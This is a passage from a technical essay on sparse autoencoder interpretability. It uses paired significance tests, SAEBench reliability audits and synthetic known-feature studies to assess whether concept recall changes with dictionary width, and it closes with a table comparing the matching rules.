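Concept recall rises from 72% to 75%. Since both dictionaries face the same concepts, the appropriate test is a paired one (the exact form of McNemar's test). It ignores the 73 concepts whose verdict stayed the same and asks how often a fair coin would divide the other 27 at least as unevenly as 12 to 15. With $b$ concepts lost and $c$ gained,

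$$p = \min\left(1,\; \frac{2}{2^{\,b+c}} \sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\right)$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.70, so the rise could easily be due to chance. An approximate 95% interval for the change is from a 7-point fall to a 13-point rise.

Even so, more than a quarter of the verdicts changed. The paired test cannot detect this because it only compares the number of concepts lost with the number gained. If 50 had been lost and 50 gained, $p$ would be 1.

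Step 2 includes a second seed because judging whether 27 changes is a lot requires knowing how many would occur without any change in width. If two narrow dictionaries with different seeds also disagree on about 27 concepts, the changes are not evidence that width matters. If they disagree on only eight, width probably explains most of the changes.

Changing the random seed can shift a result as much as changing the width. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) measures how much of a lost brightness signal its SAEs could restore. With 32 active latents, SAEs of width 2,048 trained with three different seeds restored 63%, 64% and 46%. SAEs trained with one seed at widths of 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 restored 63%, 32% and 54%. The experiment tests steering rather than concept recall, but anyone with only one run per width could have mistaken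 some of the seed noise for an effect of width.

### What 26 concepts can resolve

With the 26 first letters, even a large change in concept recall can be compatible with chance. If five letters are lost and none gained, $p$ is 0.06. Six losses and no gains, a fall of 23 percentage points, bring $p$ below 0.05. If one letter is gained, eight must be lost for $p$ to fall below 0.05.

A short list is also weak evidence of stability. If none of the 26 verdicts changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as 11% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). With 100 concepts and no changes, the limit is 3%.

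A study needs a long list of concepts when many verdicts change in both directions. In the invented example, where 27% of verdicts change and the net gain is three points, a study would need roughly 2,350 concepts for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. This calculation assumes that verdicts change independently, which is optimistic for a list of related concepts.

### Inspecting the lost concepts

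Inspection can show that several latents in a wider dictionary cover what one latent covered in a narrower one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained TopK SAEs at nine widths from 512 to 131,072 on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. One of their concepts was the prefix "a". In a 512-latent dictionary, one latent fired on 88% to 100% of the examples for each of four longer prefixes, "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 latents, its counterpart still fired on every "ah" example but on only 24% of "ab", 34% of "ap" and 39% of "as". Three other latents now covered "ab", "ap" and "as", one each, and fired on 78% to 89% of the examples for their prefix.

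A single-latent rule could reasonably count "a" as lost at this point, but the F1 for "a" rose again in still wider dictionaries. Peng and colleagues had predicted this from a theory in which the model builds its vectors from a fixed set of features. Under this theory, small dictionaries combine a general feature with its specific ones, and large enough dictionaries have room for both. A comparison of two widths could therefore show a gain, a loss or no change, depending on which two the researcher picked. With three or more widths, it is better to publish each concept's full sequence of verdicts.

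Sparsity may also have caused the loss. Peng and colleagues used 32 active latents up to a width of 4,096, then 64, and 128 for the two widest dictionaries. When they used 128 for the smaller dictionaries too, the dip in F1 for "a" disappeared. The same rule applied at the same widths can therefore count a concept as lost in one series of dictionaries but not in another, depending on how many latents are active.

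Peng and colleagues tested prefixes, places and species, and mean F1 was highest at 65k or 131k latents at every level of each hierarchy. They chose the latent and its firing cut-off on training examples and computed F1 on held-out ones, so selection on the test data doesn't explain the higher F1 at these widths. On Gemma Scope, however, single-latent F1 for first letters was lower at 65k than at 16k. The two studies used different models and different sparsity, and either could explain the disagreement.

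They also measured stability without a concept list. In 4,096-latent dictionaries, about 73% of the decoder directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every wider dictionary. When they compared activations instead, the shares were 60% and 66%. This suggests that a large minority of latents change substantially with width, so we should expect some verdicts to change even under a good rule.

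### How reliable the SAEBench scores are

Much of the published evidence on width comes from SAEBench scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the suite's evaluations, including sparse probing, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). The audit repeated each evaluation on the same SAE with five random seeds, tracked scores during training, and compared scores with ground truth on synthetic data. It did not cover the absorption score, so it is not evidence for or against the finding that absorption grows with width.

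To measure noise, Chanin used four public SAEs, two of them Gemma Scope dictionaries from the same layer. If repeated evaluations of one SAE have a standard deviation of $s$, single runs of two SAEs must differ by about $3.93s$ to be distinguishable at the 95% level. The audit was not designed to compare widths, but its results allow a comparison:

| Score | 16k | 65k | Change | Smallest reliable difference between single runs |
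|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench probing, k=1 | 0.756 | 0.722 | −0.034 | 0.035 |
| SAEBench probing, k=5 | 0.871 | 0.852 | −0.019 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes, k=1 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k=5 | 0.806 | 0.800 | −0.006 | 0.008 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.287 | 0.174 | −0.113 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.302 | 0.351 | +0.049 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.138 | 0.094 | −0.044 | 0.083 |
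| TPP, 500 latents | 0.400 | 0.345 | −0.055 | 0.039 |

Both kinds of probing use a single latent (k=1) from the same two dictionaries, but one score falls with width and the other doesn't change. SAEBench's original version uses five datasets in this audit, while sae-probes, a later addition, uses the 113 from Kantamneni and colleagues and tunes its classifiers more carefully. The choice of concepts and the way the probe is trained can therefore determine whether width appears to matter.

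The fall of 0.034 is almost exactly at the limit of what single runs can resolve, but averaging over several runs lowers that limit. By Chanin's formula, the multiplier of 3.93 drops to about 2.3 with three runs per SAE and 1.5 with five (the paper gives 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula). The averages in the table come from five runs, so the fall is probably real for these two dictionaries, though a difference in L0 or training may have caused it rather than width.

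The large drop in SCR at 10 latents is well beyond the noise, but TPP is much harder to interpret at small budgets. At 20 latents, the budget SAEBench uses for its main results, the 65k dictionary scored 0.045, and two single runs would need to differ by about 0.063 to exceed the noise. Any one comparison of widths at that budget is weak evidence, though a trend that recurs across many dictionaries is stronger.

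Repeating an evaluation doesn't capture differences between training runs. Chanin measured these differences with four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained from three seeds. For SAEBench probing at k=1, the choice of SAE accounted for 5% of the variance in scores and the training seed for 71%. A different SAE scored highest for each seed, and the same happened for SCR and TPP at 10 latents. Only seven of 34 scores clearly separated the four SAEs. Of those seven, four measured reconstruction or the share of live latents, and two were sae-probes at k=1 and k=5.

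The scores did better on four SAEs that differed more, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka. Chanin compared the spread between SAEs with the fluctuation of each SAE's score from one checkpoint to the next:

| Score | Spread divided by fluctuation |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 14.2 |
| sae-probes | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| SAEBench probing | 2.8 to 4.2 |
| SCR, up to 20 latents | 3.5 to 3.9 |
| SCR, 50 latents or more | 1.5 |
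| TPP, 5, 10 or 500 latents | 1.1 to 1.6 |

All these SAEs had 32,768 latents, so the results don't show how well the scores distinguish SAEs of different widths. A fourfold change in width may well have a larger effect than a small change to a Matryoshka SAE. But when the published difference between widths is small, as it is for k=1 probing, a single training run at each width is not enough to distinguish them.

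### Does a falling removal score mean a worse dictionary?

Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP, partly because they can fall as training continues. Chanin treats this as a sign of a bad score, since training should improve an SAE. SCR fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs when 10 latents were switched off, and TPP fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more were switched off.

That assumption is questionable, because Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increases with training time. A dictionary could improve overall while its concepts became harder to remove with a few latents, and a falling SCR would then accurately reflect that difficulty.

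The synthetic tests are harder to dismiss. Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the true features, and SCR with 10 latents ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The rank correlation between SCR and how closely decoder directions matched the true features was −0.64 at 500 latents and +0.65 at 10. But in smaller tests on altered versions of the data, the 10-latent correlation ranged from −0.10 to +0.90. TPP with 10 latents had almost no correlation with how closely the directions matched.

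Both scores nevertheless distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones well. On a 16k Gemma Scope dictionary, SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero when Chanin replaced the weights with random ones and kept L0 the same. TPP also fell to about zero, though from only 0.046. The score for probing with five latents fell only from 0.858 to 0.744. Passing this test therefore doesn't guarantee that a score can rank trained dictionaries.

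This changes how to interpret published width trends more than it changes the numbers. The fall in SCR from 16k to 65k is good evidence that switching off the 10 highest-ranked latents removes less of the unwanted signal in the wider dictionary, but only weak evidence that the wider dictionary has learned worse features.

### Tests with known true features

Chanin's synthetic tests use data from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*. Their standard model has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active on each sample. Each activation vector is a sum of feature directions,

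$$a = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero when it is inactive) and $b$ is a fixed offset. The most common features fire on up to 40% of samples and the rarest on 0.05%. There are 128 trees containing 10,880 of the features. A feature below the top of a tree can fire only when its parent does, and no two children of the same parent fire together. Weak random correlations link features further.

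Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score a dictionary's directions by pairing latents with true features one to one so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. With $L$ latents and $N$ features, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

where $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$. They also compute F1 between each latent's firings and those of its closest true feature, and the share of latents whose closest feature is different from every other latent's, roughly speaking. That last score, which they call uniqueness, falls when several latents share a feature.

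The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, with a mean F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the same activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. Single latents detect features less accurately than probes do, even when every feature is a direction by construction.

All the SAEs in the study had 4,096 latents, so it did not test the effect of width. A study that does should use a fixed list of features instead of averages. Suppose a dictionary grows from 4,096 to 8,192 latents, its existing matches keep an average similarity of 0.75, and the new ones average 0.45. MCC falls from 0.75 to 0.60, even though the dictionary kept its existing matches and gained thousands of partial ones. Mean F1 has a related problem. Because it averages over latents, it does not fall when a feature has no latent, and it counts a feature with five latents five times.

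Chanin's audit used the same data to test probing. For the features the dictionaries had room for, probing accuracy at k=1 had a rank correlation of 0.70 with MCC. At k=16, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A concept-recall rule with k=16 and a pass mark of 0.95 would therefore count nearly every concept as found in those SAEs. It would look very stable across widths for much the same reason as the rule that accepts every concept.

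### Known features at more than one width

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, compared two widths directly. The data had 256 true features in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs. In half the pairs, one feature could fire only when the other did. With the same sparsity penalty and 20 runs at each width, ReLU SAEs gave these averages:

| | 256 latents | 512 latents |
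|---|---|---|
| Share of true features matched at a cosine of at least 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| Share with a best cosine of at least 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Median best cosine | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Active latents per sample | 78 | 120 |
| Runs in which a feature had two close latents | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Wider dictionaries matched the features better by every measure, but the number of features recovered at the stricter threshold rose only from almost none to about nine. Chance explains little of the improvement in the median, because going from 256 to 512 random directions in 64 dimensions would raise the best cosine with a given feature only from about 0.34 to about 0.37.

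The comparison does not isolate width, because the number of active latents also rose by half. In both dictionaries, that number is far above the true average of about six active features. A rule based on firing would give a very different result from the cosine rule, because the average latent in the wider dictionary fires on 23% of samples, while a typical feature is present on 3%. If any activation above zero counts as firing, a latent that fires this often cannot exceed an F1 of about 0.24 for a typical feature, however well its direction matches.

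Plascencia then ran 3,300 further fits with a more common training method, varying the penalty, the width and the share of linked pairs. None recovered the full set of features, and the average share matched did not exceed 0.046 in any setting. Reconstruction in the original runs was nearly perfect. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap between reconstruction and recovery on synthetic data with 3,200 features, where three SAE designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Concept recall therefore needs its own test, even when a wider dictionary reconstructs better.

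Results are more encouraging on simpler data. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) varied width from 50 to 10,000 latents on data with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 independent features in 1,000 dimensions. It tested whether the latents for a pair of features were the ones that fired when both occurred. Scores rose sharply as the number of latents approached the number of features, then stayed high. A matching rule that showed no rise there would miss a real gain.

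The sparsity penalty can affect whether a feature count stabilises as the dictionary grows, even when the number of features is limited by design. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) counted features in small networks trained on simple logical tasks, using dictionaries from half to 16 times the size of the network's hidden layer. The count levelled off with larger dictionaries when the penalty was strong enough, but kept rising when it was very weak, which the paper attributes to feature splitting.

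Synthetic tests can show how often a rule finds features that are absent, misses features that are present, or gives a different result only because the dictionary's width changed. There is little reason to trust a rule on a language model if it fails these tests. But passing them doesn't show that the rule will work there, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how often they fire, or whether all of them are single directions. Human concepts may also correspond to combinations of features. Chanin included targets that combine two or three features for this reason, such as whether features 17 and 1,098 both fire, but the right mixture of simple and combined concepts is unknown.

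### The rules compared

Which rule to use depends on what should stay the same as the dictionary grows. The table leaves out the concepts, test data and L0, which must stay constant under every rule.

| Rule | What it holds constant across widths | Known bias | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, F1 | One latent and a pass mark | Falls with splitting and absorption even if the information remains | Can one latent detect the concept? |
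| One latent, precision | One latent and a pass mark | Still passes when the latent covers a tiny part of the concept | Is there a latent that gives reliable examples? |
| Probe with fixed k | Number of latents | Small k penalises splitting; large k can accept almost everything | Can k latents detect the concept? |
| Up to three latents joined by OR | Largest group size | More candidates in wide dictionaries; subtracting chance can overcorrect | Can a few on/off latents cover the concept? |
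| Smallest sufficient group | Target score | May include latents that respond to quirks of the data | How many latents does detection take? |
| Absorption score | Probe directions and test tokens | Can count fine splitting as absorption | How much of the concept's direction comes from other latents? |
| SCR or TPP | Number of latents switched off | Misses latents for rare cases; depends heavily on the budget | Can a few latents remove the concept without damaging others? |
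| Cosine with a known direction | Similarity threshold | Ignores when the latent fires | Does the dictionary contain the direction? |

Using two of these rules on the same concepts is often more informative than refining one, because their biases differ.
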